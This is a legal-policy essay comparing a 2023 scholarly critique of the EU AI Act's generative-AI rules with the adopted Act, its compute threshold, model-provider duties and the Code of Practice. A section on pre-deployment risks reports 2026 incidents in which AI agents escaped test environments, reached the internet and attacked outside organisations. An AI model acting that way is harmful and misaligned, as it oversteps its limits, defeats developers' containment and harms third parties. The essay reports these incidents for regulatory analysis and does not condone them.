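# Hacker, Engel and Mauer's 2023 critique of the EU AI Act's rules for generative AI, compared with the law adopted in 2024

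## How the EU's draft AI Act came to cover generative models

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, three legal scholars at German universities, discusses how the law should govern large generative AI models. These are systems such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion, which produce text, images, audio or video on request. The three scholars mainly criticised the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a draft. They thought the draft gave the makers of these models duties they could not fulfil, and they wanted most of the obligations to fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the final text differs from every draft available to them.

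An EU regulation begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament each decide what amendments they want, then negotiate a single text. Hacker, Engel and Mauer were writing after the Council had settled its position but before Parliament had.

### A law built around uses

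The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, aimed to "address risks of specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels. It banned a few practices outright, including some forms of social scoring. Most of the Act's duties applied to the next level, high-risk uses. Limited-risk systems had to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they were dealing with a machine, and the remaining systems carried no new obligations.

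A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside approval, such as a medical device, or if it served a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields like education, recruitment, credit and law enforcement. The firm marketing such a system, its "provider", had to use high-quality data, document the system, allow for human oversight, show that it was accurate and robust, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk, but chose the narrower scheme partly to keep compliance costs down. In its impact assessment, it expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal that followed in 2023.

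This scheme depends on what the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* calls a system's "intended purpose", an idea taken from product safety law. A program for ranking job applicants has such a purpose, and its maker can test it for that, but a language model that can rank applicants, summarise patient files and write stories does not. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) observe that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the risk categories because, by definition, it lacks the specific purpose that would determine its category.

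The proposal did address model makers in a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force), which said that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the providers of finished systems. The Commission had in mind models trained for a single task, and assumed that providers would get whatever information they needed from their suppliers. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, criticised the draft for being based on a single firm that markets a system and is responsible for it. Real AI value chains, the sequences of firms between a model's maker and the people its output affects, take many forms, of which CEPS described seven. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that under the original Article 28(1), a firm that adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on the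 firm's own data), would take on all the responsibilities of a provider.

### The authors and the versions of their paper

Hacker holds a chair for law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina. When the paper appeared, Engel was at Heidelberg University and Mauer at the Humboldt University of Berlin. Hacker, Engel and Theresa List first made the argument in *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models*, published on 20 January 2023 on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. They used ChatGPT to write parts of the technical introduction, which they marked in italics. They proposed transparency duties, risk management limited to actual high-risk uses, and content moderation rules for generated output.

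The paper went online on 5 February 2023 and reached its eighth version on 12 May. The versions differ in ways that matter for any comparison with the final law. In the 5 April version, Hacker, Engel and Mauer attack the Council's draft and a plan then circulating in Parliament. They also propose terms for the value chain, in which the "developer" creates and pre-trains a model and the "deployer" fine-tunes it for a particular use. (In the adopted Act, a "deployer" is instead anyone who uses an AI system professionally.) They did not set out three layers of obligations until the 12 May version, which proposes minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for high-risk uses, and rules on collaboration between the firms involved. Long passages from a late version also appear in Hacker's *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), dated 22 May and written for a hearing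 of the German parliament, the Bundestag. The testimony lists the paper as forthcoming at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### The Council's text of December 2022

The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's text. Slovenia, in the second half of 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the Act. France reversed this in May 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records that member states discussed the French text on 17 May, and that its definition of general-purpose AI already included open-source software. Hacker, Engel and List recalled that hardly anyone outside specialist circles debated the amendment. The Czech presidency wrote the final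 version. The member states' ambassadors agreed on it unanimously on 18 November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the subject famous. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December.

The adopted text, in the annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", for example translating, answering questions, recognising speech or images, and generating video or audio. Such a system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. The definition depends on the kind of function and sets no threshold for size or versatility, so on its face it could cover both GPT-4 and a program that only translates. Hacker, Engel and Mauer found the definition too broad.

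Under Article 4a, a general-purpose system had to meet only the requirements in Article 4b and a few general provisions, including the bans and the transparency rules. The Article 4b requirements applied even if the provider marketed the system as a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to the customer.

Article 4b required any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider had to carry out the conformity assessment itself, monitor the system after release and keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. It also had to cooperate with firms building high-risk systems on its product and give them the information they needed to comply,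 subject to protection for trade secrets and intellectual property.

The sixth paragraph of Article 4b was easy to overlook but perhaps the most important. It required providers of general-purpose AI to read any reference to a system's "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as its "possible use" as a high-risk system. Article 9, on risk management, required providers to identify the known and foreseeable risks most likely to arise in view of the intended purpose. The provider of a recruitment tool would therefore have to identify the risks of using it in recruitment, while the provider of a general-purpose model would have to identify the risks of every high-risk use to which someone might put it, which Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought impossible. However, Article 9 covered only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

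None of this would have applied directly. The Commission first had to adopt implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. After a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, these acts were to "specify and adapt" the requirements in light of technical feasibility, the nature of the systems and the value chain. The governments gave themselves the final say over the result. For supporters, this answered the charge that the rules were excessive, because the Council was committing to regulate general-purpose AI while leaving open how heavy the duties would be. It also meant that nobody in early 2023 could know what compliance would require, so confident claims that it would cost a lot or a little are hard to check.

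Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that the system might be misused. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies. But Hacker, Engel and Mauer held that a maker of a truly versatile model could almost never exclude high-risk uses in good faith. The good-faith clause favours their reading, though much would have depended on how strictly authorities applied it.

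The Council justified the arrangement by the need for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". General-purpose systems were to be subject to "proportionate and more specific requirements" than ordinary high-risk systems, and their providers were to help downstream firms whatever form the final product took.

### Parliament's two texts of 2023

Parliament was slower, so it could react to ChatGPT. Its first reported plan, which emerged on 7 February 2023, was to add generative AI to the Annex III list, which would have made the whole category high-risk. An exception would have covered output that a human had reviewed and for which a person or organisation was legally responsible. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, relying only on press reports, thought the exception was aimed at news organisations, where an editor checks a text and the publisher is responsible for it. They rejected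 the plan because it was even broader than the Council's.

In their text of 9 May, Parliament's negotiators dropped the general presumption and created a separate Article 28b for "foundation models", a term from computer science. Two committee votes carried the text forward on 11 May. Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Unlike the Council's definition, this one takes versatility into account, and Hacker welcomed the change.

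Article 28b set duties for the developer of every foundation model, whatever the model's eventual use. The developer had to identify and reduce any risks it could reasonably foresee to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, as well as to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It had to involve independent experts in this work and document the risks it could not remove. It also had to govern its training data with attention to bias, keep the model at appropriate levels of performance, interpretability, corrigibility (the ability to correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and demonstrate those levels through testing.

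The fourth paragraph, which Hacker, Engel and Mauer nicknamed the "ChatGPT Rule", added three duties for generative models: to disclose that AI is at work, to guard against output that breaches EU law, and to publish information on the copyrighted material in the training data. Under other provisions, a firm that substantially modified a system took over its provider's duties, and rules governed information sharing between the two. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June.

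Hacker, Engel and Mauer sorted this text into the three layers of their own proposed scheme and noted where it agreed with their suggestions. The version of their paper with the layers appeared a day after the committee votes, so the scheme cannot be treated as a forecast made before Parliament's position was known, though the dates alone don't show who influenced whom. They still opposed the general risk assessment, which in their view amounted to treating every foundation model as high-risk.

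Parliament's supporters saw that early assessment as the purpose of its approach. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss, described the aim as a "holistic value chain" perspective, according to Gstrein and colleagues. A bias in a language model, for instance, arises in training, and Parliament wanted developers to address it at that stage, regardless of the final application. Testing would make models more reliable, and documentation would give others some insight into how they work.

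### Why put duties on the developer

The best argument for regulating the developers of generative models is that firms building on those models may be unable to meet some requirements themselves. Suppose a firm of twenty people rents a language model and uses it to build a tool for screening job applicants, which the draft classed as high-risk. Article 10 of the draft required training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and to be examined for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The firm can examine the data it used to fine-tune the model, but it has never seen the far larger body of text on which the developer first trained it. If training on that text led the model to mark down applicants with foreign names, the firm may detect the fault and patch its own product, but it cannot inspect the original data or retrain the model. Access to the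 model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would help with the patch but would not reveal the data.

The argument is stronger when a thousand firms use the same model. Each inherits the same fault and has to find it separately, often with less money and expertise than the developer, while a repair by the developer reaches all of them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* makes the same argument about the eventual deal, that rules on models bind few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their products. CEPS was wary enough of this dependence to recommend that the Act discourage high-risk uses of general-purpose models through an application programming interface, the remote connection customers use to send queries to a model.

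Hacker, Engel and Mauer accept much of this. They acknowledge that firms downstream may be smaller and less sophisticated, and that whoever has to meet the high-risk requirements will need the developer's data and expertise. They call this a dilemma because the developer does not know what its customers will do with the model. The argument from access is therefore very strong for duties about training data, testing and documentation, all of which the developer controls, but weaker for assessing the dangers of a particular hiring procedure, which the developer may never hear about.

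### From rival drafts to law

The Council and Parliament negotiated through the autumn of 2023. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted Parliament's position, and general-purpose AI became one of the most contentious subjects. Spain, which held the Council presidency, told the other governments in a note of 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) that both texts aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the value chain. But the Council would have regulated systems with possible high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission, while Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves and write the duties into the Act.

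The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 after a final session of about 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The EU published it on 12 July as Regulation 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August.

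## The authors' case against the drafts, and the replies to it

Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that the definition in the Council's text covered too many systems, that its risk rules demanded an analysis nobody could carry out, and that only the largest companies could afford to try. The complaint about risk analysis matters most, because if it is wrong, a broad definition does little harm and compliance may be fairly cheap.

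### A definition that covers simple systems

The Council listed image and speech recognition among its examples of "generally applicable functions". In the 5 April version of *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer object that a program that only recognises speech would therefore count as general-purpose AI. They propose a stricter test that requires significant generality in a system's abilities, tasks or outputs. A system wouldn't pass just because other firms can build it into many products, since they can do that with very simple algorithms too.

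Hacker made a similar distinction when he explained Parliament's term "foundation model" to the Bundestag. He counted GPT-4 and Luminous, a German language model, as foundation models because they can summarise, complete and write text, but excluded a classifier that can only tell humans from dogs in pictures. He wanted lawmakers to abandon the term "general-purpose AI system" because engineers use it inconsistently, if at all.

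A defender of the Council could reply that narrow systems can also do harm. Police forces and immigration offices might use the same speech recogniser to transcribe interviews, and if it failed on certain accents, it would fail everywhere it was used. But a speech recogniser has a known function that its maker can test, so rules based on intended purpose can handle it reasonably well. The paper's objection therefore seems right, although the word "significant" leaves authorities to decide how general a system has to be.

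### Every risk of every high-risk use

The central argument is based on Articles 4b and 4c. A chatbot that writes party invitations can also rank job applicants. Its developer knows this and so cannot claim the good-faith exemption in Article 4c. The developer must therefore analyse the risks of every high-risk use on the Act's list, and test the model's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for each one.

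Hacker, Engel and Mauer considered this hardly feasible and extremely expensive. The right way to reduce a risk often depends on how a customer sets up the system, and there is no customer yet at the time of the analysis. Many of the uses would never come about, so much of the work would be wasted. They put the point less strongly in their March 2023 summary of *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* for an Oxford law blog, where they wrote that mitigating every conceivable high-risk use "may be overly burdensome and unnecessary". This claim is weaker because lawmakers can reduce a rule's burden without giving up the rule.

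Some critics thought the Council had asked too little of developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing from a research institute in London and Brussels, calls Article 4c a loophole. The institute feared that developers would use a standard legal disclaimer to pass all responsibility to firms that lacked the resources or access to deal with the risks. If so, developers would never have carried out the impossible analysis. But the institute did not discuss the good-faith condition, which would have made a standard disclaimer risky for any developer that knew how customers were using its model.

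A better reply is to concede that nobody can foresee every use and to require less of developers. Some risks are common to many uses. A language model may invent facts, treat certain names worse than others, reveal private text from its training data or help people write malicious code, and its developer can test for all of these without knowing who the customers will be. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) takes this middle position. It agrees that a high-risk label for language models could hold back European AI, but argues that transparency duties alone are insufficient, because people who know they are talking to a machine still cannot tell its true answers from its made-up ones.

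Even industry accepted that developers could test models in this way. Google's October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, opposes most binding rules for models but grants that foundation models "benefit from risk assessment and mitigation". It compares performance tests for models to crash tests for cars. The comparison helps the case for binding rules, since we can learn something about a car from a crash test no matter who later drives it.

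The impossibility argument mostly fails against this more modest duty, but a narrower point survives. A developer can measure how often its model invents facts but cannot say whether that rate is acceptable, because that depends on the use. One error in fifty may not matter in party invitations but may be dangerous in summaries of patient files, unless the hospital has a doctor check each one. The developer can fix some of the problems, but the firm that knows how the model will be used has to judge the remaining risk.

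The Council's text left some room for such a division, since the Commission could have used its implementing acts to limit the analysis to common risks. Hacker, Engel and Mauer therefore had a strong case against Article 4b as written, but a much weaker one against any assessment of models.

### Who could afford to comply

The Council's rules also covered open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Hacker, Engel and Mauer expected many of them, along with other small developers, to drop out, leaving the market to companies like Google, Meta and Microsoft with its partner OpenAI. This would have worked against the Digital Markets Act, which the EU had just adopted to restrain dominant platforms. Hacker also argued that rules deterring large models could increase emissions, because many firms can adapt one such model without repeating the energy-intensive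 first stage of training.

Hacker himself later cited the best evidence against the cost argument. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, his response to the political deal of 8 December, Hacker (2023) cited a study by the nonprofit The Future Society, which expected compliance to cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). He placed the original ChatGPT in this class. He wrote that everyone, including the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, "can and should" spend that much on basic safety practices.

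This does not refute the earlier complaint, because Hacker was defending a set of basic practices, which would cost far less than an analysis of every listed use. A percentage of development costs is also a poor guide to the burden on a volunteer project with a tiny budget, which may need the same legal advice as a large company. But the figure makes it hard to argue that any serious duty on models would drive out small developers.

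Hacker had also become much less protective of open source. He recommended banning the open release of models trained with as little as 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the adopted Act's upper tier. He argued that anyone who can download a model can easily remove its safeguards.

Lawmakers also have to decide which small firms to protect. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that an exemption for open-source models could hurt small businesses, because the duties would then fall on whoever fine-tunes the model into a product. Far more small firms build on large models than train them. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted to help the firms that build on models by making developers cooperate with them, so their competition argument depends on how well those cooperation rules work.

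### Parliament's two attempts

Parliament's February plan would have made generative AI high-risk by default. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected that harmful output was the exception, so the plan would burden every developer because of what a few people did with the models. They also argued that the cost would again favour large companies.

They also thought that the human-review exception would work badly. If someone asks ChatGPT to write a birthday invitation and sends it to friends without checking it, the exception does not apply, because nobody has reviewed the text or holds editorial responsibility for it. Yet even a badly written invitation harms no one. Someone else might generate hundreds of hateful posts, read each one carefully and publish them under their own name. Because a human has reviewed these posts and a person is responsible for them, the exception on its face covers the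 kind of output that worried Parliament.

One could reply that the posts would still be illegal under hate speech laws, and that Parliament could have required review by someone other than the author. Neither reply solves the problem with the invitation. The developer also has to know before release whether the high-risk rules apply, but the exception depends on what users later do with each text. The plan had few merits, and Parliament's negotiators dropped it.

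The replacement, Article 28b, was a more serious proposal, but the scholars called its general risk assessment "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se". Hacker quoted this passage to the Bundestag. Parliament had acknowledged in a recital that risks can stem from the specific use of a system, but it still asked developers to manage them at the level of the model. The scholars thought developers would again spend heavily on risks that might never materialise.

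"Tantamount" goes too far, because Article 28b did not require human oversight or the conformity assessment that high-risk systems must pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the article so incomplete that it asked negotiators to add an independent outside assessment before release. But Parliament also required developers to consider the environment, democracy and the rule of law, which the ordinary high-risk rules did not. It is hard to say how a developer would show that it had reduced its model's risk to democracy, so the complaint about vague, hypothetical analysis seems fair here.

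Other parts of Article 28b were easier to check. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an evaluation that scored ten model providers from 0 to 4 on each of 12 requirements in the draft Act. This cannot prove that the providers were able to comply, but it suggests that outsiders can check at least some duties without knowing how customers will use a model.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer also objected to Parliament's proposal that firms using high-risk systems assess the impact on fundamental rights. They considered these rights too fuzzy to translate into technical requirements, and argued that the proposal rested on a legal mistake because the rights generally bind the state, not private companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to keep the assessment. The legal objection does not seem decisive, since a legislature can require a company to consider effects on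 people's rights whether or not the company could itself violate them.

### The preference for technology-neutral law

These objections reflect a more general view that laws which name a technology go out of date quickly. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought that the AI Act and the EU's planned rules on AI liability might be outdated before they were adopted, and that the Digital Services Act was outdated immediately after its adoption because it did not cover generative models. However, in the March summary of *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, they say that they can neither confirm nor refute the general claim that technology-neutral laws work better.

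Data protection law is probably their best example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever technology processes it, including any used to train a language model. The scholars were particularly concerned about model inversion attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs training data from the finished model. On 30 March 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The service was back by 28 April, according to press coverage cited in *Dual Governance* (2023).

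So the GDPR, a general law, could be applied to ChatGPT within months of its release. But it protects personal data, and does little about a model that explains how to write malware. The scholars' own proposals also show the limits of general law, because they include special transparency and content moderation rules for large generative models. The Commission's 2021 draft did not mention generative models at all, and it fit them poorly because its duties depended on a product's intended purpose, so it is doubtful that the draft went wrong by being too specific about technology.

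### Three layers and the screw analogy

The second layer of the alternative scheme of 12 May 2023 would apply the full high-risk rules, including formal risk management, only when someone used a model for a high-risk purpose, and mainly to the firm responsible for that use. The other two layers would set minimum standards for every large generative model and require firms to cooperate.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer defend the second layer with an analogy from product safety law. A screw for a spaceship must meet strict aerospace standards, but a screw sold in a DIY shop need not. They wanted to treat generative models the same way, so that a firm using a language model to score CVs would have to manage the risks of doing so, but a person using the same model to write a birthday invitation would not.

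Google also wanted regulation to depend on how AI is used. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* recommends regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and leaving the most advanced models to a code of practice. Google had an obvious interest in this, though that does not make the argument wrong. The scholars' proposal was much stricter, since they wanted binding duties on every large generative model, including some on training data and cybersecurity.

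Hacker, Engel and Mauer deliberately made those upstream duties an exception to the screw analogy. They wrote that some risks are so important that the law should address them at the level of the model. Their main example was bias, because a developer can deal with it most effectively when collecting and selecting the training data.

The analogy has a more basic problem. Aerospace manufacturers buy screws made to a higher standard than those in a DIY shop. The firm that scores CVs often uses the same model as the person writing the invitation, so any fault in the model affects both.

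By December 2023 Hacker was making this argument himself. He wrote that fixing an error "a thousand times" in deployment was worse than fixing it once in the model, and called developers the "least-cost avoider", a term from law and economics for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In May he had told the Bundestag that the rules for all foundation models should not include risk assessment and management, but by December he wanted mandatory red teaming for all of them, in which testers try to get harmful or faulty output from a model.

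This was a large shift in seven months but not a complete reversal, because red teaming is a limited set of tests and Hacker never endorsed the Council's analysis of every possible use. He wrote the statement alone, so it is not evidence of what Engel and Mauer thought.

### Risks that arise before a model has customers

The screw analogy also assumes that a component is harmless until someone uses it, which was a reasonable assumption about language models in 2023. Hacker told the Bundestag that the greatest danger was "not the model, but humans using it for malicious purposes". *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) likewise recommends focusing on specific tasks for most regulatory goals "until further evidence is gathered", because harm often arises when people interact with AI rather than during training.

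Some further evidence came in the summer of 2026. In July an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of its kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked outside organisations. In both cases the harm came from the developers' own testing, without any customer putting the model to a high-risk use.

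A rule that applies only once a system is put to a high-risk use would therefore have imposed no duty to prevent these incidents. The minimum standards in the scholars' first layer might not have helped much either. They included cybersecurity, but the scholars took that duty from an article of the draft Act that was mainly about protecting an AI system from attackers, and here other people needed protection from the system. This is the clearest gap in their scheme, though not much of a criticism of their foresight, because the chatbots of early 2023 could not have carried out such attacks. A few incidents cannot show how common the danger is, but they show that a developer may need to manage risks before it has any customers.

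Parliament's approach would not necessarily have closed the gap, because a model can cause harm during the assessment required before its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to notify regulators when they begin large training runs and to disclose how capable their models are. These measures would have given authorities earlier warning, but notifying regulators does not make a test environment more secure.

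Lawyers dispute whether the adopted Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, when the European Commission asked both companies for information. The Act exempts research activities, but Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

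Hacker praised the research exemption in December 2023 but warned that its boundaries were "somewhat ambiguous" for academics who publish their models in open repositories.

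## What every model developer owes: the proposal and the adopted Act

The adopted Act regulates models separately from the products that other firms build on them. Articles 51 to 56 put duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, whom Hacker, Engel and Mauer call the developer. Some of these duties apply to every such model, and others only to the most capable, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

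### The two tiers

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of all providers, which the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the documentation to the authorities on request. It must tell firms that build on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to comply with the Act. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the content used to train the model, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

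Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, or red teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would need 3.6 × 10^25, and its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

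The threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models. The European Commission has estimated that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies do it. Computation is a rough measure of danger because better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, and lets the Commission move a model into the upper tier because of its abilities or its reach. The Commission can also change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51*.

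### The proposals and the law side by side

The proposals in the table come from two versions of the paper. The 5 April version of *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* contains the stricter definition, the data audits, staged release and binding codes. The later version, which Hacker quoted to the Bundestag, contains the remarks on copyright and the list of minimum standards for all models, which adds cybersecurity and sustainability.

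| Matter | Proposal of 2023 | Adopted Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Significant generality" in abilities, tasks or outputs | "Significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Adopted |
| Performance reporting | Report performance, and where training data came from | Document both for authorities; inform firms that build on the model | In part |
| Harmful-content incidents | Report incidents and the response to them | Report serious incidents, upper tier only | In part |
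| Emissions or energy | Disclose emissions where feasible; choose the greener of two equally good model types | Record known or estimated energy use | In part |
| Training-data audits for bias | Audit data for misrepresentation of protected groups, in proportion to the firm's size | Document any methods used to detect bias | Absent, apart from documentation |
| Copyright | Disclose works that may be protected, without checking each one | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | In part |
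| Cybersecurity | Duty for all models | Duty for the upper tier only | In part |
| Risk management | Only for high-risk uses | Systemic risks, upper tier only | Contrary above the threshold, adopted below it |
| Staged release | Release powerful models step by step | No such duty | Absent |
| Open-source relief | Duties that developers large and small can meet | No documentation duties for open models below the upper tier | In part |
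| Codes with binding effect | Yes | Voluntary code, which the Commission may make generally valid | In part |

The definition of a general-purpose model is the clearest success. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make it more concrete. As a rough indicator, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech, however much computation their training took. Hacker, Engel and Mauer had complained that the Council's draft would cover this kind of program.

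The most surprising omission is a duty for developers to address bias, which was Hacker, Engel and Mauer's main example of a risk that developers should deal with themselves. The adopted Act only requires developers to describe their methods for detecting bias, "where applicable", in non-public documents. The duty to examine training data for bias stays with providers of high-risk systems, even when they have never seen the model's training data.

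Secrecy also limits the value of the energy rule. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted regulators, watchdog groups and others to be able to compare models' emissions. The Act lets the Commission prescribe a method for measuring energy use, which would make the figures comparable, but the provider gives them only to authorities. The scholars also proposed a "sustainability impact assessment" that would have obliged developers to choose the less polluting of two equally good model types. Articles 51 to 56 contain no equivalent.

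Hacker, Engel and Mauer worried that developers could not practically determine which works in their training data were protected by copyright. Experts often disagree about whether a work is protected, and a developer that had trained on 20 million images could not be expected to have lawyers review each one. The scholars suggested that developers list everything that might be protected and let authors decide whether to assert their rights. The Act does not require the legal review, but it also requires much less than a list of works. Under the template of July 2025, a developer names its main datasets and the largest websites from which it collected text or images. A photographer may therefore learn that the developer copied from a site that hosts her pictures without learning whether it used any of them.

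The Act's rule on incidents is narrower than the table may suggest. An incident is serious if it leads to, for example, a death, severe damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A chatbot that produces racist jokes for a week would probably not qualify, although Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted developers to report this sort of event.

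### Whether the upper tier is what the scholars rejected

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks at the level of the model, a requirement that Hacker, Engel and Mauer opposed. Before the Act was adopted, the Bundestag's digital committee asked whether generative AI needed a systemic risk analysis like the one that the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires of large platforms. Hacker answered that society should study such risks, but that the AI Office, national regulators or nonprofits might do so, because developers were "arguably not well-placed" for the task.

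Article 55 avoids the paper's strongest objection, that nobody can work through every high-risk use of a versatile model, because it does not require developers to do so. It covers systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. A developer must assess, for example, whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, which it can test in its own laboratory before it has any customers. It does not have to check whether one bank's credit-scoring tool treats applicants fairly, which is the responsibility of the bank and its supplier. The duty also applies to far fewer firms than the Council's rules would have done.

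The objection to vagueness is harder to answer. The definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", wording hardly more precise than the references to democracy and the rule of law in Parliament's draft. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written soon after the political deal, likewise asked for more clarity about what makes a risk systemic, and noted that it is difficult to match systemic risks to highly capable models. A mediocre model with many users may pose more risk to society than a very capable one with few users.

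The scholars were also less opposed to a special tier for large models than their attack on model-level risk management implies. Their content moderation proposals included comprehensive audits for models with particularly many users, and a wider compliance system modelled on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that developers are poorly placed to assess such risks, unless they had only risks from illegal and harmful content in mind. They would have selected models by number of users. Under the Act, models qualify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and the number of users is one of several criteria when the Commission designates a model itself.

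### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains much of the detail that the Act lacks. Independent experts wrote it under the AI Office's supervision and published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier.

The safety chapter deals with the vagueness mainly by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the company defines levels of risk in advance, usually by what the model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. This is a weakness, because the company proposes the standard it has to meet. It then tests the model, normally with help from outside evaluators,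 and reports the results to the AI Office by the time of release. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so some open-ended analysis remains, but assessing the four named risks is a much narrower task than surveying every possible use.

Staged release reappears in the Code in a weaker form, as one of the measures a company might take. For example, the company could first give access only to vetted users or hold back the model's weights. A signatory need not stage its release if it can make its model acceptably safe by other means.

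Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and describes compliance with the Code as voluntary. Meta publicly refused to sign. A company that does not sign loses a convenient way of proving compliance, but it must still fulfil the Act's duties and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission could also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act. This power is the closest thing in the Act to the binding codes of the April 2023 version.

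### Hacker's verdict on the final text

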